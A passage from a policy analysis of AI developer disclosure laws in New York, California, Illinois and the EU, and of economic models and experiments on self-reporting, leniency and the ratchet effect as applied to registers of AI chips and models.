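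California may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. SB 53 restricts the internal-use summaries further, to staff with a specific need to know. These rules limit who can read a report, but like New York's, they do not limit its use against the developer. California also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but it offers no leniency for doing so, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

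Illinois's SB 315 largely copies SB 53 but also makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which describes the Illinois law as the legislature sent it to the governor. It takes effect at the start of 2027. The auditor may see all material reasonably needed for the work, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied and where it has materially deviated. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency may read the full report, while the public gets a summary. The committee's account doesn't state the fines or mention any limit on using an audit against the company that paid for it.

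An audit gives officials a second account to compare with the developer's own. But it only tests compliance with the law, and Illinois does not require anyone to declare chips, so an auditor there would have no particular reason to look for undeclared ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Trade associations opposed a separate California bill to register AI auditors, arguing that the auditing profession is still "virtually non-existent" and lacks common standards. An early version of SB 53 also required annual audits, with results sent to the Attorney General, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

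### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to report their holdings, because its notification rule depends on training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. At full speed, the example company's 40,000 declared chips would pass the threshold in about three days. Since the company would have planned the run in advance, the two weeks could begin before training starts.

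Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the compute, time and energy used in training, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" makes an omission punishable in itself, but only if the Commission's request covered the omitted fact. If the Commission asked the company to list every building that housed chips used for a certain model, leaving out the leased one would be a violation, but if it asked only for the total compute, the company could answer fully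 without mentioning the building.

The fines are also far larger than in the American states. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments that the developer made under a code of practice, but the Act does not specify how much credit to give for them.

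Article 78 obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. This confidentiality is also meant to protect investigations and legal proceedings, so the article keeps information from competitors but leaves officials free to act on it. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

The closest EU assurance to a safe harbour was the code of practice's grace year, which ended on 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office would presume good faith and not reproach signatories that were still implementing their commitments. This assurance appeared in the Commission's questions and answers, not in the Act. It did not cover non-signatories, and it did not mention past violations that a signatory might uncover and report.

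The Commission gave up little by making this promise, because its power to fine these developers began only on the day the promise ended. A signatory mainly needed to know whether the Commission might later fine it for something that happened during that year. "Will not reproach" suggests that it would not, but the general FAQ's weaker "not necessarily" leaves this uncertain. If a signatory had told the AI Office in June 2026 that it was not yet protecting its weights as the code required, it would have had a few weeks to fix the problem before the same officials, with the admission on file, gained the power to fine it.

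The grace year still had some use. Companies could sign before all their procedures were ready, and officials could learn about problems while they had little power to compel cooperation. For a register of holdings, a better assurance would state how facts disclosed before the deadline will be treated after it.

### California's abandoned liability shield

In 2025 California legislators considered a much larger reward for openness. SB 813 would originally have protected developers from lawsuits if they submitted to private inspection. The version the governor signed in September 2026 kept little of either the inspection or the protection.

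Under the first substantial draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), the Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would need a plan for making developers disclose the risks they had detected, their incident reports and their efforts to reduce risk. Certification would give defendants an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. A defendant could defeat such a claim by proving only that the model was certified when the injury happened, unless the defendant had acted with intentional misconduct.

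The draft's supporters thought that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and make high standards a commercial advantage. A group of academics and civil society experts added that government agencies struggle to keep up with AI, while independent experts could revise their standards quickly. Another argument was that having to satisfy a certifier would give developers a reason to disclose more to it than the law required.

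The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) found that the bill offered too much protection, which it described as "near total immunity". In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also feared that companies would avoid examining certified models for dangers so that nobody could later prove they had caused harm intentionally. If so, the protection would have discouraged companies from gathering the information that certifiers wanted.

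The committee was also concerned that certifiers would compete for developers' business and might lower their standards to win it. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it followed good standards and let the court decide whether that was enough.

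Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of 1 May 2025, which gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. In the self-driving example, the family could have used internal messages about the safety problems to overcome the developer's presumption, and the company operating the cars would have had no such presumption.

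The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed this presumption when they rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards. Legislators later dropped the commission too.

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria for recognising expert auditors by 1 January 2028, but developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore mention its audit in court, though the Consumer Attorneys believed it could do so without the bill.

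The final law requires less disclosure than the first draft and offers less legal protection. The first draft would have required certifiers to report each year on the combined results of their assessments and on whether developers had made the requested changes. The final law instead requires auditors to report on their own methods, funding and governance. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as the first American framework for independent assessment of AI risks. The law may help a market for auditors develop, but it gives developers almost no legal reason to disclose anything to them.

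### Proposals in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, introduced in June 2025, would also give developers some protection from liability in return for disclosure. To qualify, a developer would publish documentation of its model, including the main instructions that shape its behaviour. It would then be immune from certain civil suits over the model's errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use it to serve clients. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

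The argument for this exchange is that a doctor who knows a model's limits is well placed to catch its mistakes and already owes the patient a duty of care. However, a patient harmed by a fault that no doctor could have noticed might be left without compensation. The bill would also reward companies partly for documents they already publish and that California now requires in some form. The disclosure concerns how a model behaves, so it would not help officials find chips or copies of weights.

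The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, relies on inspection instead. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. A federal centre would review the results and could refer matters to the Attorney General for enforcement. The committee mentions no liability protection in return. Auditors with this access could find much that a company had left out of its own reports, but employees are likely to choose their words carefully if they know that an auditor's notes may reach a prosecutor.

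In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces it to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would apply to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the draft bill, these companies would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review the companies and would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk of the kinds the bill names.

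The draft bill would limit the harshest action the government could take based on a developer's report, which is blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts mentions no reduced fines or protection from lawsuits.

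These limits could make developers more willing to report bad news. If a test revealed a worrying ability, the company would know that no official could stop the model based on the report alone. Developers would also have fewer conflicting state rules to follow. But officials could not block a model that threatened $900 million of damage and few lives, and a court case might not finish in time to prevent the harm. The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay published alongside the June framework. He compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards.

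Under the framework, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. They could publish their criticisms, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. This matters for registers because competitors would learn little from a published review, but outsiders could not use it to check a developer's statements about compute.

### Protection for the report itself

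Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers only from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, which avoids the main objection to SB 813's first draft. An injured person would keep every claim over the harm itself, so the public would lose little by granting the protection. But developers probably worry less about being sued for filing a report than about what the report reveals. In the example, such a clause would not stop the state from fining the company for the model it failed to report.

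The federal cyber-incident statute is a stronger model because it bars enforcement action based solely on what a company reported. If New York copied that rule into the RAISE Act, its office could still send an incident report to the Attorney General, but the Attorney General would need another source, such as an employee, before suing over the report's contents. Developers would have less reason to leave out embarrassing facts. But the state might lose penalties when the company's own report was the only evidence, and a company could try to protect itself by reporting a violation just before someone else did.

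Brundage and colleagues' warning about wider legal protections closely fits the history of SB 813. The bill's first draft offered developers almost complete protection before anyone had set detailed standards for the audits that would qualify them for it.

### The four laws compared

| Law | What must the developer file? | What does a false or missing filing cost? | Who may see it? | Does the law limit its use against the developer? |
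|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Identity, owners and contacts; incidents within 72 hours; internal-use risk summaries | $1,000 a day for the disclosure statement; up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones | The state office, other government bodies and the Attorney General; the public sees a list of registered developers | No |
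| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Incidents within 15 days; internal-use risk summaries | Up to $1 million | The emergency office and Attorney General; incident reports may also go to the legislature, governor, federal government and other state agencies | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Not given in the California committee's summary | The Attorney General and emergency management agency see full audits; the public sees summaries | No limit mentioned in the committee's summary |
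| European Union, AI Act (fines since 2 August 2026) | Notice of models above 10^25 operations; serious incidents; documents and answers on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission and national authorities; the public sees a list of models with systemic risk | No, though commitments under a code of practice count when the Commission sets a fine |

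## When does a promised lighter penalty make full disclosure worthwhile?

A company that has broken a reporting rule can confess and pay a known amount, or stay silent and risk paying more. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows which choice is cheaper. The analysis applies to anyone who does something harmful that an authority can discover only by checking, such as a firm that breaks an environmental or safety rule. An AI developer with an unreported model faces the same choice.

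### The reporting condition

Let s be the penalty for a violator whom the regulator catches, p the detection probability, and r the penalty for a violator who reports. Silence costs s if the regulator finds out and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it costs p × s. A violator who cares only about average cost will report if

r ≤ p × s

Suppose the company in the earlier example would owe $100 million if officials discovered its unreported model, and it thinks there is a 20% chance they will. Silence costs it $20 million on average, so it should confess if the regulator asks for $20 million or less. If the regulator promised only to halve the penalty, the company would still save $30 million on average by hiding the model. Many companies would pay a little extra to avoid risking a $100 million penalty, so for them r could be slightly above $20 million.

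In the basic model, an inspection always reveals the truth. If officials inspected a fifth of all companies but missed half of the violations at those companies, the detection probability would be 10%, and the company would confess only if r were $10 million or less.

Charging violators who confess a fifth of the penalty does not encourage violations if r equals p × s. Before breaking a rule, a company compares what it would gain with what it expects to pay. If it expects to pay $20 million on average whether it plans to confess or to hide, a company that would gain $15 million is deterred, while one that would gain $25 million goes ahead.

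The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to inspect companies that confess. Suppose it oversees 100 companies, of which 30 have broken the rule, and inspects a fifth of them at $1 million each. That means 20 inspections. If the 30 violators confess, it inspects a fifth of the remaining 70, which takes 14 inspections and saves $6 million. In Kaplow and Shavell's notation the saving per company is

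[1 − F(ps)] × p × c

where c is the cost of an inspection and 1 − F(ps) is the share of companies that gain enough from the violation to commit it anyway. The regulator must keep inspecting silent companies at the old rate. If it took the confessions as a reason to inspect less, p would fall and the next violator would have less reason to confess.

Kaplow and Shavell also show that some inspection is always worthwhile when violators can report themselves, whereas inspections might cost too much to be worth doing without self-reporting. When the inspection rate is very low, the penalty for confessing, r, is very low too, so nearly everyone in the model breaks the rule and confesses, which leaves hardly anyone to inspect. This result assumes that everyone gains at least a little by violating, which is unlikely to be true of AI developers.

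In an earlier working paper with the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) include the cost of collecting a penalty, which they call d. For each violator who confesses, the authority saves p × c in inspections but spends an extra (1 − p) × d, because it collects from people it would never have caught. With the figures above, confessions save money as long as each costs less than $250,000 to process. That should be easy with a few dozen AI developers, though not with millions of motorists.

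Kaplow and Shavell remark that discounts in practice are often modest, even where violators have a good chance of escaping. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy may have this problem. In the earlier example, a firm would owe $650,000 if caught and up to $250,000 if it confessed and met every condition. At $250,000, confessing would be cheaper only if the probability of detection were at least 38%. A firm that had found the violation by chance could owe $350,000 if it confessed, which would raise the threshold to 54%.

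Leniency is also worth little if the full penalty is small. A developer in New York that went eight months without registering would face at most about $1.24 million in fines for a first violation. With a 20% chance of detection, silence would cost about $248,000 on average, so even a complete amnesty would be worth no more than that to the company. The same calculation gives €120 million for the €600 million fine in the European example, so a discount could change a company's decision.

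### The costs of being known to the regulator

Kaplow and Shavell's violator pays r and hears no more about it. A developer that registers may have to pay annual fees, receive inspectors and employ people to prepare its filings. Let k stand for these costs, as far as the regulator has announced them in advance. The condition becomes

r + k ≤ p × s

where s covers everything the company would lose if officials caught it, including the fees and inspections it would then have to bear. With s at $100 million and p at 20%, silence still costs $20 million on average. If k is $15 million, the regulator can charge at most $5 million for the violation. If k is $25 million, even a full amnesty fails, because confession costs $5 million more than silence. An amnesty would then be just enough if the detection probability rose to 25%.

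(If the fees came on top of the $100 million, the highest workable r would be p × s − (1 − p) × k. That gives $8 million when k is $15 million, and zero when k is $25 million.)

A regulator in this position could waive some of the fees for companies that come forward, or ask the legislature for a higher penalty. It could also raise p without hiring more inspectors. Suppose the company rents its undeclared chips from a cloud provider that must file its own report. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider will name it, and a 20% chance that inspectors will find the chips if the provider doesn't, p is 60%. Silence then costs $60 million on average, so the regulator could charge a company that comes forward up to $35 million on top of the $25 million in fees. Members of a price-fixing cartel have a similar worry, since any of them may confess first.

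The discount should also depend on how much officials already know. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they have a lot. If officials obtained sales records that raised the company's detection probability from 20% to 60%, the reduced penalty, r, could rise from $20 million to $60 million, leaving fees aside. A company that expected this increase would have a reason to confess early, whereas under a fixed 80% discount it could wait to see whether inspectors were getting closer without losing any of the discount.

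The ratchet effect would come on top of these announced costs.

### Declaring only part of the truth

A company with several things to hide can confess to the least serious of them. Kaplow and Shavell's working paper covers this with a model of several harmful acts. In the model, people report which act they have committed, and the authority then decides how often to check them.

Suppose a regulator charges nothing to a company that has hidden nothing, $5 million to one that admits a small hidden holding, and $20 million to one that admits a large one. The 2,000 chips in the leased building are a small holding, and those chips plus the unreported model are a large one. No company can owe more than $100 million in total.

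The company that has hidden both pays $20 million if it declares both. If it declares only the chips, it pays $5 million, and another $95 million if an inspection then uncovers the model. The truth is at least as cheap if

20 ≤ 5 + p × 95

so officials must inspect at least 15.8% of the companies that declare a small hidden holding. If the company declares nothing, it pays nothing unless an inspection costs it the full $100 million, so the regulator must inspect at least 20% of the companies that claim to have hidden nothing. The general formula is

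p_j = (r_max − r_j) / (s_max − r_j)

where r_j is the penalty for a company that makes declaration j, r_max is the highest penalty for anyone who reports, and s_max is the most that any company can owe.

| What the company admits to hiding | Penalty on reporting | Share that officials must inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 20% |
| A small holding | $5 million | 15.8% |
| A large holding | $20 million | 0% |

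In the model, companies that declare less need more frequent inspection. If 60 companies had hidden nothing, 30 had a small hidden holding and 10 a large one, the regulator would make about 17 inspections on average, compared with 20 if it inspected a fifth of all 100 companies. A regulator that sends all its inspectors to declared sites does roughly the opposite, and makes declaring less attractive.

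The inspection rate of zero in the last row works only if officials are sure that no company has anything worse to hide. If some company might have a still larger holding, with a reporting penalty of $30 million, the inspection rates would rise to 30% for companies that admit nothing, 26.3% for those that admit a small holding and 12.5% for those that admit a large one. The rates also assume that inspectors find every hidden holding. If inspectors missed half of them, they would have to inspect twice as often.

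### Why protection should lapse if the declaration is incomplete

In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, a person who tells the truth pays only r, and a person who lies pays the maximum. For a register, this means a company whose declaration proves incomplete should lose its discount even on the things it did declare.

Suppose the company admits to the chips but leaves out the model, and officials later find it. If the company then has to pay only the $15 million it saved by the omission, it loses nothing by trying, and the regulator can keep it honest only by inspecting every company that makes such a declaration. If the extra penalty is $60 million, the regulator has to inspect 25% of them, and if it is the full $95 million, 15.8% is enough.

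In the model, even a company with untidy records does better by declaring what it knows than by staying silent. If the company knows about the chips and sees a 10% chance that it has overlooked an AI model, declaring the chips means paying $5 million plus an average of $1.5 million for the risk that the declaration is incomplete. If it says nothing, it has a 20% chance of paying $100 million, or $20 million on average. The comparison would change if a declaration made an inspection more likely, as it might in practice.

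The threat of losing protection also pushes companies to search their records. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that this is always desirable, because a company always pays for its search, while the regulator pays for an inspection only some of the time. If the regulator inspected one company in five at $1 million each, a $3 million search would save it an average of only $200,000. The information may still be worth having for a register of AI holdings. A reasonable compromise would be to end protection for knowing or careless omissions and give companies a month or two to correct any others.

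### Does leniency invite violations?

An amnesty may reassure companies that have already broken a rule and encourage others to break it. Suppose developers expect that the regulator will soon accept $5 million from anyone who confesses, while those who stay silent pay $20 million on average. Without the amnesty, a developer that gains $12 million by reporting a model eight months late would lose $8 million on average. If it expects the amnesty, it can delay the report, confess and keep $7 million.

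The regulator can avoid this by covering only violations that happened before it announced the offer. This works once, but a second amnesty would teach developers to wait for a third. A permanent offer avoids this problem if r + k equals p × s, because confessing then costs a violator as much as staying silent did. Lowering r to compensate for fees is therefore harmless in itself. In the example with $15 million in fees, a violator who confesses and pays a $5 million penalty still loses $20 million.

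In practice no regulator can hit this point exactly. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, note that a workable scheme must make reporting strictly cheaper than silence, which weakens deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model a very small reduction is enough, but they assume that everyone knows p. If some developers put their chance of being caught at 10% and others at 30%, the regulator would have to charge $10 million or less to persuade them all to report. For the developers who put it at 30%, the expected penalty for a violation would fall from $30 million to $10 million. The regulator could make up for this with more inspections or a higher maximum penalty, if the law allows one.

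Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, summarise two arguments for accepting some loss of deterrence. Innes argues that society benefits when violations come to light, because somebody can then repair the damage. Malik argues that punishing an admitted violation is probably cheaper, since officials need less evidence and the firm is less likely to contest the penalty. Innes's argument suits a register of AI holdings. If the main danger comes from clusters and models unknown to officials, they might prefer ten violations reported late to five they never discover. The argument is weaker for a violation that does its harm before anyone reports it, such as selling a stolen copy of a model.

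### Companies that don't know what they hold

The reporting condition assumes that a company knows about its own violations. In a large organisation, finding them can be a major task. Murphy and Stranlund cite Pfaff and Sanchirico's description of the oil company Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points in just four of its plants and collected between 4 million and 7 million observations. A developer that rents computing from several providers and lets its researchers copy models between them might need months to compile an accurate list.

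Suppose a company sees a 30% chance that it has an unreported model somewhere, and that a thorough search would cost $3 million. If it doesn't search, its average cost is 30% of $20 million, which is $6 million. If it searches and reports what it finds, it pays $3 million plus 30% of r. Searching is worthwhile only if r is $10 million or less. In general, with a search cost of a and a probability v that there is something to find,

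r ≤ p × s − a / v

A company that is fairly sure of its records needs a larger discount to persuade it to search, since it would probably pay for a search that finds nothing. If v were 10%, the limit would be minus $10 million, so the regulator would have to pay the company to search. Innes showed that a discount large enough to cover the search weakens deterrence because it lowers the average penalty for a violation. A regulator might do better to make the search compulsory, or to tell companies what chip makers' sales records show about them so that they know where to look.

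Companies may also avoid looking for problems because the results could be used against them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes firms that audited themselves, corrected violations regulators might never have detected, and received significant fines. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors and the state of Colorado. Firms then called for protection, and several American states made the documents from regular environmental audits confidential and inadmissible in court. The Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1995 with a policy of reduced penalties, which some regarded as only a partial answer. In the model's terms, r for these firms was close to s, and the audit had raised p.

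### Who pays within the company

Kaplow and Shavell treat the violator as one person, but in a company a manager may break the rule while the board decides whether to report it. Masaki Iwasaki describes a model of this situation in *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). The manager owns some of the company's shares, so she loses money when the authority punishes the company. She may also be prosecuted, though this is far from certain even after the crime comes to light. As the company's penalty for a reported crime decreases, the probability that she commits the crime falls at first and then rises.

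For example, suppose the manager owns 1% of the company, and that prosecution would be as bad for her as losing $10 million but follows only one exposed crime in ten. If the board stays silent, officials have a 20% chance of discovering the crime and fining the company $100 million, so the manager's average loss is $400,000. Reducing the fine for disclosure to $50 million changes nothing, because the board still prefers silence. At $20 million the board investigates, and if it has an 80% chance of finding the crime, the manager's average loss rises to $960,000. At zero the board also investigates, but her shares no longer lose value, so her average loss falls to $800,000.

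This suggests that a regulator of AI developers should be careful about extending a company's leniency to the executives who decided to hide something. Iwasaki's result comes from a model rather than data, and he finds the pattern only within a certain range of penalties. A founder who owns a large share of a developer would also lose much more from a company fine than the manager in the example.

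### What happened in the laboratory

Murphy and Stranlund tested the reporting condition with 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student earned money from production and chose how likely an accident was, with safer production earning less. Students had a 60% chance of being inspected and were fined $2.50 if the inspection revealed an accident, so an accident cost them $1.50 on average. They then played versions in which they could disclose an accident and pay a smaller fine for certain. This fine was $2.35, $1.50 or $0.97, which is above, equal to or below the average fine for not disclosing.

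The table gives their estimates of what would happen among 180 participants. The last column is the number of accidents minus the number of fines, since every accident the authority knew about led to a fine.

| Fine for a disclosed accident | Accidents | Accidents disclosed | Inspections | Accidents the authority never learned of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to disclose | 91.7 | None | 108.0 | 36.7 |
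| $2.35 | 82.9 | 17.9 | 95.8 | 25.0 |
| $1.50 | 91.2 | 42.6 | 82.1 | 19.1 |
| $0.97 | 111.6 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 13.5 |

The results broadly support Kaplow and Shavell. When disclosure cost the same as silence on average, the number of accidents hardly changed, and the authority needed about a quarter fewer inspections and missed about half as many accidents. The lower fine of $0.97 brought much more disclosure, but the students also took less care and accidents rose by more than a fifth, which is the loss of deterrence that the critics predicted. A regulator who mainly wants to know about accidents might still choose the lowest fine, because it left the fewest hidden.

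Many students did not follow the condition strictly. Some disclosed at $2.35, although staying silent was cheaper on average. At $0.97, students still left more than a quarter of the accidents undisclosed, although disclosure was clearly cheaper. Satisfying the condition with room to spare may therefore lead most violators, but not all, to disclose.

In other versions, the students had to pay 20 cents to find out whether an accident had happened. With a disclosure fine of $0.97, which should have just offset this cost, accidents rose from 91.7 to 98.5. This fits Innes's prediction that a discount large enough to pay for searching weakens deterrence. But the authority never learned of only about 16 accidents, less than half as many as when nobody could disclose.

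The experiment differs importantly from a real confession because the students had to commit to disclosing before they knew whether an accident had happened, whereas the company with the unreported model already knows what it has to lose.

Friesen and Gangadharan instead tested whether people report accidents when lying pays. Their 115 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Queensland, also chose between safer and more profitable production. Inspectors checked half the time, and the fine for an accident was 15 Australian dollars if an inspection uncovered it and 12 if the participant reported it. Staying silent therefore cost $7.50 on average, $4.50 less than reporting. After ten rounds without any reporting, the participants played 20 rounds in one of two groups. In the voluntary group, the computer asked anyone who had an accident whether they would like to report it.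 In the compulsory group, participants had to report whether they had had an accident, so hiding one required a lie.

Participants reported 20% of accidents in the compulsory group and 10% in the voluntary group. In a simple comparison, a difference this large could arise by chance about 9% of the time, though the statistical evidence for it was stronger once Friesen and Gangadharan controlled for other factors. Almost half of the participants never reported an accident. Only five always did, and all five were in the compulsory group.

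The form of the question mattered most to people who were otherwise willing to cheat. In a separate task, the participants solved number puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins, and a third of them took more than they had earned. These people reported 5% of their accidents in the voluntary group and 18% in the compulsory group. The others reported 13% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Apparently, some people who are willing to keep quiet dislike telling an outright lie. A register could therefore require a named executive to answer yes or no when asked whether the company has any other chips or copies of its models. It is uncertain whether a company's lawyers would be as reluctant to lie as a student.

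Friesen and Gangadharan never offered participants a generous safe harbour, so their low reporting rates are not evidence against one. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, the reduced fine had to be no more than $7.50, the average cost of silence, to make reporting worthwhile. Friesen and Gangadharan deliberately set it at $12, so that anyone who reported would probably do so out of honesty. That fine was 1.6 times the average cost of silence, close to the ratio in Murphy and Stranlund's version with the $2.35 fine, where students disclosed about 22% of accidents. When Murphy and Stranlund's fine was about two-thirds of the average cost of silence, students disclosed 72%. The two experiments agree fairly well, and together they suggest that honesty produces some disclosure and a large enough discount produces much more.

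Friesen and Gangadharan also found that participants took less care once they could report accidents. They chose the option that made an accident certain in 33% of the rounds with reporting, compared with 23% of the earlier rounds, even though reporting saved them no money. The reporting rounds always came last, so the participants may simply have grown bolder with practice.

Participants in both experiments could only report an accident or keep quiet about it. They could not admit to a small violation to hide a large one, so neither experiment tested Kaplow and Shavell's predictions about partial declarations.

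## What happens when the regulator keeps the right to use what it is told?

A discount on the penalty limits what a company pays for a violation it admits. Officials may still use the admission later to sue the company over something else, inspect it more often or write stricter rules for it. Let q be the chance that they use the information against the company, and x the amount the company would then lose. The company declares only if

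r + k + qx ≤ p × s

where r is still the reduced penalty for reporting, k the announced cost of being on the register, p the detection probability and s the full penalty.

For the company with the unreported model, silence costs $20 million on average and registration costs $15 million. If the regulator charges it $5 million for the violation, declaring costs as much as hiding, and the company may as well declare. But if the company sees a 10% chance that officials will use its declaration in a way that costs it $50 million, the average cost of declaring rises by $5 million to $25 million, and the company stays silent. The regulator can restore the balance by waiving the $5 million charge, which brings the cost of declaring back to $20 million.

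(This assumes that s already includes whatever officials would do later to a company they caught. If the later loss came on top of s, a silent company would face a fifth of it too, and the regulator would only have to cut r to $1 million.)

With r at zero, the regulator cannot offer a larger discount. If the company put q at 20%, declaring would cost $25 million even under a full amnesty. The regulator would need better detection, as it would with high fees, or would have to persuade the company that q is lower, which a non-use commitment would do. If the commitment cut q from 20% to 5%, it would be worth $7.5 million to the company, more than the $5 million penalty that an amnesty forgives. But q is the company's own estimate, so a promise has no effect if the company doesn't believe it, even if officials intend to keep it.

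### How an honest declaration leads to harsher terms

The ratchet effect can discourage disclosure even by a company that has broken no rule. Suppose a developer has 42,000 chips, including the 2,000 in the leased building, and must declare its total this year. Next year the regulator will impose security measures costing $8 million on any company that it believes has more than 41,000. Leaving out the leased building would cost the developer $3 million, counting the average penalty and the trouble of keeping those chips out of its records. If the regulator could not use the declared total next year, the developer would declare all its chips. Because the regulator can use it, the developer would save $5 million by leaving out the building.

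The regulator might promise not to impose the measures on developers that declare honestly. But once it has the numbers, it will want to impose them, and developers can foresee this.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyses this problem for centrally planned economies. In its model, a planner pays a factory according to its output without knowing whether the factory is highly productive. A productive factory that reveals its productivity in the first period faces tougher terms in the second, so it may hold back. Whether it does depends on what holding back costs it now and how much it gains later, and that gain depends on how strongly the planner comes to believe that the factory is unproductive.

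The same is true of the chips. Suppose half of all developers are large, and a large developer that claims to be small avoids the full $8 million if the regulator fully believes it, but only $4 million if the regulator thinks it is equally likely to be large or small. The table shows what happens as hiding becomes more expensive.

| Cost of hiding | What large developers do | Chance that a developer claiming to be small really is |
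|---|---|---|
| $3 million | All hide | 50% |
| $6 million | One-third hide | 75% |
| $9 million | None hide | 100% |

In the middle row, a third of large developers hide. At that share, hiding saves exactly the $6 million it costs, so large developers do equally well whether or not they hide. If all of them hid, the regulator would learn nothing from a low declaration, and hiding would save only $4 million. If none hid, the regulator would believe every low declaration, and hiding would save $8 million.

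Freixas and colleagues find that getting a factory to be honest can be expensive for the planner. If a productive factory loses more by holding back when the bonus is higher, the planner should pay at least as high a bonus in the first period as it would if there were no second period. A regulator of AI developers could similarly offer an immediate benefit for declaring a large cluster, such as a faster building permit, which a developer would lose by hiding the cluster.

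The results are worse when firms' efficiency can differ by any amount. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator who pays a firm for a project in each of two periods and sees its costs, but not how efficient it is or how hard it works. They proved that no payment scheme in the first period can make every firm reveal its exact efficiency. A firm that revealed it would make no profit in the second period, because the regulator would set the payment just high enough to keep it working. If the firm instead imitated a slightly less efficient one, it would give up very little profit in the first period and gain more than that in the second.

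Suppose that omitting 100 chips from its count costs a developer $10,000 and that the cost rises with the square of the omission, so omitting 500 costs $250,000. If every 100 chips omitted saves $100,000 in later requirements, the developer does best by omitting 500, for a net gain of $250,000. Every developer would understate its count, but only by a little.

Unlike Laffont and Tirole's regulator, officials who keep a register can count chips and fine a company for leaving some out. If the average fine, allowing for the chance of not being caught, were more than $1,000 for each hidden chip, a company would lose money on average by under-reporting. The theorem is therefore a better guide to facts that inspectors can't easily check, such as how much training a developer could do with its chips if it tried.

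In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could bind itself would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore everything it learned in between. It gains from giving up the right to use information, even though it wants that information. This result may not carry over to AI developers, because the model assumes that the firm's efficiency never changes. An AI developer's holdings may double in a year, and the terms set for its old declaration may no longer be suitable.

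### Experiments on the ratchet effect

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the theory on 159 people in France, recruiting students from engineering and business schools. Some participants played firms that rented out a campus food stand, and others played talented workers who ran it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce in the basic version. Firms did not know which kind of worker they had.

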